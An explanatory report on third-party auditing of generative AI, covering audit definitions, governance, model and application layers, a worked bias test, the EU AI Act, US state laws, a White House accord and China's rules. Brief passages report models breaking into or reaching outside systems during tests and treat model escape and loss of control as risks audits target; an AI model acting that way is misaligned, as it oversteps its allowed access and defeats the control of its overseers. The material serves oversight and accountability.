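# Third-party testing and auditing of generative AI for ethics and transparency

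## What is a third-party audit of a generative AI system?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or code in response to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the most familiar kind. In a third-party audit, a body independent of the company that makes the system and of its customers checks the system or the company against stated criteria. Some criteria are ethical, such as whether the system disadvantages particular groups of people, produces harmful content or leaks private data. Others concern transparency, such as whether the company has described its training data truthfully and labelled AI-made content as such. Auditors did comparable work on company accounts, factories and food long before they audited software, and most of the vocabulary comes from that earlier work.

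### The basic terms

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, describe auditing as a systematic process in which someone independent gathers evidence about an entity, weighs it and tells the people who have a stake in the result. An evaluation is narrower. It measures how a model or system behaves, for example how many of a chatbot's answers to medical questions contain an error, and it can stop at the number. An audit goes on to compare the number with a requirement. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also distinguish verification, which means confirming that a particular claim is true. A developer's statement that it removed home addresses from its training data calls for verification; how often the model still gives out addresses is a matter for evaluation. One audit can include both. (Their paper deals with the safety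 and security of the most capable models, but the definitions don't depend on that.)

On the stricter view, an audit must also end in a verdict. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) use this requirement to distinguish audits from risk and impact assessments, which may end in a ranked list of concerns. The verdict provides assurance, meaning justified confidence for people who cannot check for themselves. An auditor who took the company's word for half the facts can offer less assurance than one who checked them all.

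Certification is a formal statement that a product, process or person meets specified requirements. Accreditation is formal recognition that a body is competent to test or certify. The Standards Portal's *Conformity assessment approaches* reserves both terms for third parties, so a manufacturer can declare that its own product conforms but cannot certify it. Much of this system does not yet exist for AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that certifications of competence in AI assurance exist, but that no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issues one. It also warned that certifying audit methods while the technical standards are still changing could suggest a consensus that experts have not reached.

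*Conformity Assessment Basics*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines the first party as the supplier, the second as the buyer or user, and the third as an independent entity with no interest in dealings between the other two. A developer makes a first-party check when it tests its own model and publishes the results in a system card, the document that describes a model and the tests run on it. A hospital that tests a chatbot before buying it makes a second-party check.

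In practice, people use these labels inconsistently. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that some people call a consultant's work a third-party audit even when the company under audit hires and pays the consultant. It also notes that investigations by journalists and academics do not conventionally count as audits, although such investigations have produced some of the best-known findings of bias in AI.

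Transparency and auditability are separate properties. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of a system to undergo independent, systematic assessment, whether or not it is transparent or explainable. A company could publish long descriptions of its model but keep no logs that would let anyone check them. A system could also be auditable even if its company published almost nothing, as long as the company showed an auditor everything.

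### Why a hiring classifier is easier to audit

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. The main measure is the impact ratio, which divides the share of one group that the tool selects by the share for the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Lam and colleagues, who carried out audits under this law, stress that calculating the ratio requires many decisions, beginning with whether "selected" means getting an interview or getting a job. But the tool has one task and a simple output, so the ratio is easy to calculate once the auditor and the company have settled those decisions.

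A chatbot has no built-in selection rate, so an auditor who wants to measure one must first define it. The chatbot's possible inputs and outputs are practically unlimited, so an auditor can only sample them, and the choice of sample affects the result. The same model may draft tenancy letters, tutor children and summarise patient notes, and conduct that is harmless in one of these uses may be unlawful in another. Companies also adjust the model and the software around it, and people start using it in new ways. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

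Responsibility for a generative AI system is split between the developer, which trains the model, and the many deployers, which build products on it and add their own instructions, data and filters. The developer cannot foresee every product, and deployers usually cannot inspect the training data. When a product harms someone, it is often unclear which company should have prevented it.

Any AI system is easier to audit than people in one respect, because anyone with access can query it repeatedly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) contrasts this with an auditor who suspects a firm's human recruiters of discrimination but cannot show them the same applicant a thousand times. For a generative system, the results are faithful to how it would behave in practice only while users get the version that the auditor queried, so the paper seems to go too far in treating them as guaranteed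 to be faithful. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

### Three layers: company, model, product

In *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) divide the audit into three layers to address the split between developers and deployers. Mökander and other co-authors had proposed this scheme for language models a year earlier, and the 2024 paper extends it to generative AI.

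A governance audit examines the company that builds the model, including who is responsible for what, how staff collect training data, which tests they run and what records they keep. It can establish that the company has a working procedure for catching bias and a named person who must act on it, but not that the model is unbiased, because a careful procedure can still produce a bad model. After a 2018 study found that commercial gender-classification systems made more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, the vendors quickly improved their products. The speed of the improvement suggests that better results were already technically possible and that the problem was poor risk management, which a governance audit is meant to detect.

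A model audit tests the trained model before anyone builds it into a product. One proposal is to test performance, robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, and information security, meaning how hard it is to extract training data. Information security matters for privacy because researchers have recovered memorised training images from image generators. Model auditors should also review the training data, and can sometimes trace a bias in the model back to it. A model audit cannot determine whether the model discriminates unjustly, because that depends on how the model is used and on the country's law.

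An application audit examines the finished product. In the functionality part, auditors check whether the product's purpose is lawful and fits the uses the developer intended for the model. In the impact part, they assess only the product's effects on users and others, regardless of its design or purpose. This is the layer at which an auditor can find that a particular chatbot, in a particular job, treats one group worse than another. Application audits are poor at identifying causes and diffuse social effects. For example, it has long been difficult to determine whether Facebook's recommendation algorithms cause political polarisation.

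The layers depend on information from one another. An application auditor cannot check a product against the model's intended uses unless the developer has documented them, and failures found in products help improve the model only if the developer has a process for receiving reports of them. Brundage and colleagues go further and conclude that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited.

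Researchers disagree about what an audit can be. Lam and colleagues want criteria that let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion. Mökander and colleagues doubt that anyone can write standards covering most of the harms of a model with so many uses. They therefore favour open-ended searches for risk when auditing the company and the model, and keep compliance checks for applications. The two positions are compatible if pass-or-fail audits apply wherever somebody has specified how the model will be used. Audits of the company and the model would then give weaker assurance, because nobody can "pass" an open-ended search.

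### What the auditor can see

Casper and colleagues sort auditors' access into types. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, like any user. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the values it computes while handling an input), and can train it further. They also include "outside-the-box" access, which covers material around the model, such as documentation, source code, training data and the developer's internal test results.

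The term "white-box" is used in different ways, which can mislead readers. Mökander and colleagues use it for access that extends to a company's staff, facilities and records, and Brundage and colleagues include training data. A narrower meaning, which covers the model's weights but not the company's records, is more useful because an auditor may have access to one without the other. A governance audit mainly needs records and interviews. Many application audits need only black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* sets this as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system.

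### An audit in six steps

An audit needs a criterion, an auditor, access, evidence, a report and a consequence. Suppose that an energy supplier runs a chat assistant and promises that "our assistant treats users fairly". As it stands, two honest auditors could study the same assistant and reach opposite verdicts. Raji and colleagues recommend narrowing such questions with the help of existing law: instead of asking whether an advertising platform is biased, ask whether it violates the disparate-treatment provisions of the Fair Housing Act. Where no statute supplies the test, someone has to write one. For the energy supplier it might read:

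> The auditor sends version 4.2 of the assistant 1,000 English-language requests for help with an unpaid bill. The auditor sends each request twice, changing only the customer's name, so that one name suggests group A and the other group B. The share of replies that mention the hardship payment plan must be at least 95% as high for the worse-served group as for the better-served group.

Suppose the assistant mentions the plan in 900 of the replies to group A and 810 of the replies to group B. The ratio is 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.90, which is below the threshold, so the assistant fails. The nine-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 percentage points if the replies are independent.

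Every part of that criterion reflects a choice: which version, which data, which groups, what counts as a good outcome, and which measure. Lam and colleagues require a company to state and defend such choices in a hiring audit. Choosing 95% is a value judgement that data cannot settle. So is requiring equal shares, since statistical definitions of fairness often exclude one another. The criterion also covers much less than the promise. It leaves out tone, other languages and long conversations, and a pass would justify only the claim that the assistant passed this test. For hiring tools, Lam and colleagues therefore add criteria on governance and risk assessment, including a requirement that the person accountable for bias have influence over changes to the product.

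A precise criterion can still be the wrong one. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a published method, while courts and regulators were dealing with complaints about how it had obtained the faces.

The hiring-software company Pymetrics helped frame the questions its auditors would ask in what they called a "cooperative audit", and Raji and colleagues conclude that this compromised the auditors' independence. In the audit of HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, the auditors had too little access. They reviewed documentation for only one of its assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. An energy supplier could limit an audit in the same way by giving the auditor a policy document but no working copy of its AI assistant.

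An auditor can run its own tests or check the company's. Lam and colleagues call these direct assessment and indirect verification, and they base their procedure on indirect verification. The company submits its test results, and the auditor checks them, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. They argue that this is efficient and keeps the auditor at a critical distance, since auditors who run the tests themselves end up judging their own work. They concede that direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping, in which the auditor repeats the company's account without verifying it. For a chat assistant, direct testing is probably the better choice, because sending it 2,000 messages costs little.

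A usable report states whether the system met each criterion, gives the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion, and says what the audit did not cover. Brundage and colleagues would add the conditions under which the conclusion stays valid. In this case, the report should expire when the supplier replaces version 4.2. HireVue did not report its audit openly. It handled the publicity itself and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the report, so outsiders could not freely compare the publicity with the findings.

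Last, somebody has to act on the findings. The supplier might have to repair the assistant and face the same test again, lose a certificate, or answer to a regulator. Otherwise it can ignore the report. Repeating audits also matters. According to Raji and colleagues, recurring audits revealed that Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop. They add that when the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces little follow-up, a third-party audit may function no differently from a first-party one.

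### From outside investigations to a designed system

Mökander and colleagues date the field to *Auditing Algorithms*, a 2014 article by Christian Sandvig and colleagues. Outsiders carried out the investigations that made the field famous. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict reoffending. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which led vendors to quickly repair the gender classifiers it studied. NIST had tested face recognition for years before it measured differences between demographic groups in 2019. It found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

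Raji and colleagues asked in 2022 how to turn such efforts into a dependable system. They compared audit schemes in finance, health, transport, environmental protection and other fields on five features: how the schemes choose targets and scope, how they keep auditors independent, what access and legal protection they give auditors, how they set professional standards, and what they require after an audit. Every scheme gave auditors some way to see confidential information, but auditors of AI mostly had none, which Raji and colleagues judged the field's most serious weakness. They proposed a national system for reporting AI incidents, a board to oversee auditors, accreditation, and a register holding at least a summary of every audit.

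The paper concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable, and that the result depends on how the institutions around the audit work. The evidence is indirect because it comes largely from other industries, with a focus on the United States. The paper also appeared months before ChatGPT, so its AI cases are hiring tools, advertising systems and face recognition. The authors caution that they reviewed the five features one at a time, although these may work only in combination. For example, access may achieve little unless the auditor is independent.

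## What do laws and agreements require?

Most legal duties on generative AI in December 2026 concern what a company does or discloses. For example, it must not offer an app that undresses people in photographs, and it must publish a summary of its training data. A duty to be audited is much rarer. It requires a company to let an independent body check whether it has followed the other rules. Without such a check, a false training-data summary can stay online until a regulator, journalist or litigant tests it.

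According to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), developers generally assess their own risks and publish the results under the laws of California and New York and parts of the EU AI Act, while a new Illinois statute adds independent verification. Two older laws in neighbouring fields also require audits: New York City's law on hiring tools and the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers the largest online platforms.

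### What companies must disclose under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 takes effect in stages. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, it bans nine practices, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. The ninth ban, which lawmakers added through a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus, starts in December 2026 and covers systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. These bans prohibit companies from offering such products but don't require anyone to inspect a product first.

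Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is about letting people know when they are dealing with AI. A company that provides a chatbot must design it so that users learn they are talking to a machine, unless a reasonably observant person would find that obvious. A company that provides a generator of text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that AI made or altered it. The marks must be robust and reliable only as far as current technology allows, and tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. The Omnibus gave companies whose generators were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

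Deployers have duties of their own under the same article. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one, with a lighter form of disclosure for evident art and satire. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs a label too, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. National authorities enforce most of this, and the Commission's AI Office takes over where one company built both the model and the product. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. (Smaller companies get the lower of the two.)

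No independent body has to check any of this. Under Article 50, the energy supplier from the earlier example must make clear that its chat assistant is a machine, but it does not have to find out whether the assistant mentions the hardship plan equally often to both groups of customers. Discrimination law may still apply to the outcome, but it does not require an independent audit either.

Article 53 applies one level up, to developers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks and go into many products. They have four main duties:

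- They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits.
- They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- They must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

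The technical documentation is the most relevant to bias because it must cover where the data came from, how the developer filtered it and, where applicable, what methods the developer used to detect identifiable biases. The public never sees this document, and the published summary is much less detailed. The summary's template calls for the main types of source, such as public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, and a list of the most heavily scraped web domains. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

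These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The developer writes the documentation and the summary itself, and Article 53 does not require a third party to confirm either.

The Act's most direct rules on bias do not apply yet, because the Omnibus postponed them to December 2027. They will require providers of "high-risk" systems to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The Commission's overview lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and exam marking among the high-risk uses. Most providers will assess their own conformity, and assessment by an outside body will be compulsory mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already need it. A general chatbot adapted to rank job applicants would therefore be subject to the bias rules, but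 in most cases the check would be first-party.

### Outside evaluation under Article 55

Article 55 of the EU AI Act adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses). It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article does not specify who performs the evaluation, so a developer could read it as permitting only internal tests.

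The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice narrows that choice. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must have adequately qualified independent external evaluators test these models, in addition to their own staff, and must give those evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources.

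The Code allows two exceptions to external evaluation. A developer can skip it for a particular risk if the model is demonstrably about as safe in that respect as another model that has already gone through the full process. A developer can also proceed without external evaluators if it searched early and found none suitable. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A developer that finds no suitable evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain their absence in its report to the AI Office.

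The second exception is understandable because few organisations can do this work, but it weakens the incentive to pay for more of them. A developer that advertises for a month and attracts no qualified applicant can still release the model. The rule's strictness will probably depend on how the AI Office judges such searches.

The Code requires an outside evaluation but not an audit. The evaluators measure how the model behaves, and the developer decides whether the results are acceptable. The subject matter is also narrow. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; offensive cyber capabilities; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A developer could therefore conclude that discrimination by its model is a systemic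 risk and have outsiders test for it, but it is not obliged to reach that conclusion.

When the Code appeared, Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Act still binds developers that did not sign, and they have to show compliance in some other way, which may or may not involve an outside evaluator.

### The AI Office's powers and first requests

The European Commission could not punish breaches of the EU's rules on AI models until 2 August 2026, when the rules became enforceable (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The AI Office can now demand documents, carry out evaluations and request access to models. These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI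 models*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing a request for information is itself an offence.

Article 92 contains the most interesting of these powers for third-party auditing. The Commission can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance or when there are signs of systemic risk. It can demand access through the developer's API or other technical means, including the source code. Such an evaluation would avoid a common weakness of private audits, because the company would not choose the evaluator or the questions. The article allows evaluations in particular cases but does not require regular ones.

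The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when enforcement of the EU AI Act began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A team of that size can read documents from many companies, but it could hardly run its own extended tests on every model and new version. Outside experts could help it cover more of them if it has the money to hire them.

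According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in dealings with the Office, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading. The Office expected developers to have already worked out whether the model rules and the systemic-risk rules applied to them, drafted the documentation, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55.

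The Office has also opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The reporting channel could matter as much for ethics as for safety. For example, if a company that runs a tutoring product notices that the underlying model treats some pupils worse than others, it can now report this to the Office.

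### Disclosure laws in California and New York

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys many American proposals for third-party checks, including state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. The Center, a digital-rights organisation, sees advantages in outside assessment, including fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise. It also warns that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend and that people disagree about which risks are important. If a legislature orders an audit without specifying which risks to assess and how to measure them, the auditor and the company will decide.

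The most similar state laws are those of California, New York and Illinois. They cover "frontier models", which all three states define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue together with affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, starts on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with a law that uses the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

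The template focuses on catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that gave worse medical advice to women than to men would not qualify, however many people it harmed.

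Large developers in California and New York must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce such risks. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a transparency report with basic facts about the model and summaries of the risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if people are in imminent danger. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million in California. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

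On third parties, both laws require only that the developer's framework explain how it uses them to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. Latham & Watkins reads this as a commitment the company defines for itself. A developer that made little use of third parties would apparently comply by accurately describing that limited use.

California's other disclosure law, AB 2013, deals much more directly with privacy and copyright. Since 1 January 2026, it has applied to anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians, regardless of computing power or revenue, and it covers systems released since 2022. The developer must post a high-level summary of the datasets it used. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, the number and types of data points, whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer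 bought or licensed them, and whether it used synthetic data. The law exempts security tools, aircraft systems and some national-security systems.

AB 2013 requires no audit and sets no penalty of its own. To enforce it, a consumer or state lawyer would probably have to rely on California's general law against unfair business practices. AB 2013 covers far more companies than SB 53 and a topic that affects far more people, but it is also easier to satisfy with vague answers, because developers decide how much detail to give in the required "high-level" summary of their training data.

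### The Illinois audit

In early July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), making Illinois the third state with such rules. The act is the first US law to require large AI developers to undergo an annual independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states' rules.

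Some duties, such as registering with the state, begin on 1 January 2027. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Under the enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly, the duty to publish and follow a framework starts on the same day, so an auditor would have no Illinois framework to audit against before then.

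In the audit Latham & Watkins describes, the developer hires and pays the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may impose security conditions, such as forbidding copying, restricting note-taking and making the auditor read documents on the developer's premises.

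The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. It must describe each material deviation, explain the reason for it and recommend improvements. It must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The report must disclose the method, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

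This requirement comes closer to the strict definition of an audit than anything in the EU's Code of Practice, because someone other than the developer gives the verdict. But the verdict is about compliance with the Act, which largely requires the developer to follow its own framework. If a framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model before release, and the developer releases one without the test, the auditor should report a material deviation. If the framework never promised the test, the auditor has less to object to. The list of required contents doesn't oblige the auditor to query the model, so a firm could meet it by examining records and interviewing staff. By contrast, evaluators under the EU's Code test the model but give no opinion on the company.

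The redactions are another weakness, because the developer makes them and even the state receives the redacted version by default. The attorney general could presumably obtain the full report in an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one. Some redaction is justified, since developers have legitimate secrets to protect and a report that explained how to defeat a safeguard would be dangerous.

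Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, but 0.006% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The EU's 3% ceiling would allow a fine of $1.5 billion for the larger company. A large developer may therefore worry more about the published verdict than the fine.

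A developer can also satisfy the Illinois law by complying instead with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state agency has designated as substantially equivalent. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois also bars its local governments from regulating AI. If that provision is as broad as the firm's summary suggests, the state would gain audits for catastrophic risks but prevent cities such as Chicago from copying New York City's bias audits of hiring tools.

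### Rules for the auditors themselves

California and Virginia began with the auditors. In 2026 both states passed laws about independent verification organisations (IVOs), the name US state bills use for private bodies that verify AI developers' compliance. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, supports this kind of legislation and gave evidence for the Californian bills. The optimism of its *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* is therefore unsurprising, but its account of what the bills do is straightforward.

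California's SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for independent verification organizations. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not registered from offering or conducting AI audits. According to the Transparency Coalition, neither law requires developers to commission an audit.

Registering auditors before requiring audits makes some sense. If the requirement comes first, as in Illinois, companies have to find auditors before anyone has agreed on what makes one competent. But registration could hinder the academics and journalists who investigate AI on their own initiative. Whether AB 1405 affects them depends on how regulators apply its definition of an audit. A broad reading would make unpaid outside scrutiny harder in California, where many of the developers are based.

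Virginia's HB 797 only instructs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of independent verification organisations (IVOs), under an existing agency or a new one, and recommend legislation. It imposes no duties or penalties on developers or auditors. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

### The White House accord

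The main commitment to outside auditing at the federal level is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI. Several of these companies had disclosed before the signing that their models had broken into or reached outside systems during tests. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as formalising self-regulation in response to a run of safety failures.

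*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that problems get fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all these people and make sure the company acts on them.

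The accord contained no dates. On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and the White House announced a timetable. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, by 31 December 2026 each company is to set up an internal team and engage an outside auditor to "monitor model safety", and announce how it will introduce technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

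The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirement, though it mentions that laws or regulations may eventually follow. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might face a lawsuit for deceiving customers or investors, but nobody could enforce the accord against a company that openly missed the deadline.

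Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for finishing an audit. The auditor also arrives up to a month before the minimum standards, so at first it may have no agreed criterion to apply. Its task is unclear too. The accord describes someone who assesses whether the company's controls work, which is a governance audit. The December statement refers to monitoring model safety, which sounds more like continuous testing of the models, and a single firm may not be good at both.

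Avani Desai criticises the accord for not defining who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. For example, a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Desai has a commercial interest in stricter qualifications for auditors, because Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance. But the omissions are real, and Illinois's statute deals with several of them.

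The accord also differs from the Illinois model in who receives the findings. The auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's own board. That could improve decisions inside the company, especially if executives have been keeping bad news from directors, but it gives customers and the public little assurance unless the company also publishes the report. Because the listed risks are weapons, hacking and loss of control, an auditor could do everything the accord calls for without asking about discrimination, personal data or labels.

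The accord also probably could not replace the Illinois audit. Illinois accepts federal laws, regulations and guidance documents of equivalent strictness, but a pledge with no standard for auditors and no duty to publish would be hard to call equivalent. A later federal rule based on the accord might qualify.

### Testing before launch in China

China's rules cover more of the ethical subjects than any of the US measures above. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. Providers must take steps against discrimination when they design algorithms, choose training data and train models, and must respect privacy and intellectual property. They must also uphold "core socialist values", so the same apparatus checks for discriminatory answers and enforces political censorship.

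In China, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. A 2024 technical document, later developed into a national standard, sets the kind of precise criterion that most Western rules lack. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank covering political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights, including privacy. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Because the threshold applies to the whole sample, a model could give dozens of discriminatory answers and still pass.

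The provider may carry out this assessment itself or hire a third party. Officials can inspect the service afterwards, and the provider must then explain the source, scale and type of its training data. Authorities can order corrections or suspend the service. Separate rules, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden marks in its metadata. The state makes the final decision on whether a service is acceptable, so the system is a form of government approval in which private testers may take part. It gives the public little independent evidence about how any particular model performed.

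### Which rules reach which subjects

The table leaves out SB 813, AB 1405 and HB 797 because they deal with auditors and set no requirements for AI systems. "Outside check" covers only checks that the rule itself calls for, not a regulator's general power to investigate.

| Rule | Bias | Privacy | Training data | Labelling | Catastrophic risk | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 50 | No | No | No | Yes | No | None |
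| EU Article 53 | In documentation | Indirectly | Yes | No | No | None |
| EU Article 55 and Code | If the developer identifies it as systemic | If the developer identifies it as systemic | No | No | Yes | External evaluation, with exceptions |
| EU high-risk rules (December 2027) | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | For a minority of systems |
| California AB 2013 | No | Disclosure of personal data | Yes | No | No | None |
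| California SB 53, New York RAISE | No | No | No | No | Only this | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No | No | No | Only this | Annual audit from 2028 |
| White House accord | No | No | No | No | Mainly this | External auditor, voluntary |
| China's generative AI rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Third party optional |

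## How is a model's behaviour tested from outside?

China's standard sets both the number of questions and the pass mark. Outside testers elsewhere usually have to choose both, and how much a clean result means depends on those choices. Most have only black-box access, which lets them write pairs of prompts to look for bias, run a ready-made benchmark, ask people to attack the system, or use one AI model to question another.

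### Paired prompts and the demographic parity gap

The audit of the energy supplier's chat assistant used paired prompts, which differ only in a group marker, in this case a name. The marker can also be a pronoun or a stated religion. The tester sends each prompt in a new conversation so that the first reply can't influence the second. Each reply is then scored by a fixed rule, such as 1 if it mentions the hardship plan and 0 if it doesn't. A single name also hints at age and social class, so a careful tester uses many names for each group.

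The tester then compares the averages. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, define the demographic parity gap as the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

> |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|

Here x is an input, f(x) is the model's scored output, A is the group, and E is the average. The vertical bars remove any minus sign. The energy assistant mentioned the plan in 90% of replies to one group and 81% of replies to the other, so its gap is 0.09. The criterion for that audit used a ratio instead. For rare outcomes, the gap can be small even when the ratio is large. If a chatbot insults 2% of one group and 1% of another, the gap is only 0.01, but it insults the first group at twice the rate.

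The pass mark can be a limit on the gap, as in the procedure that *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes.

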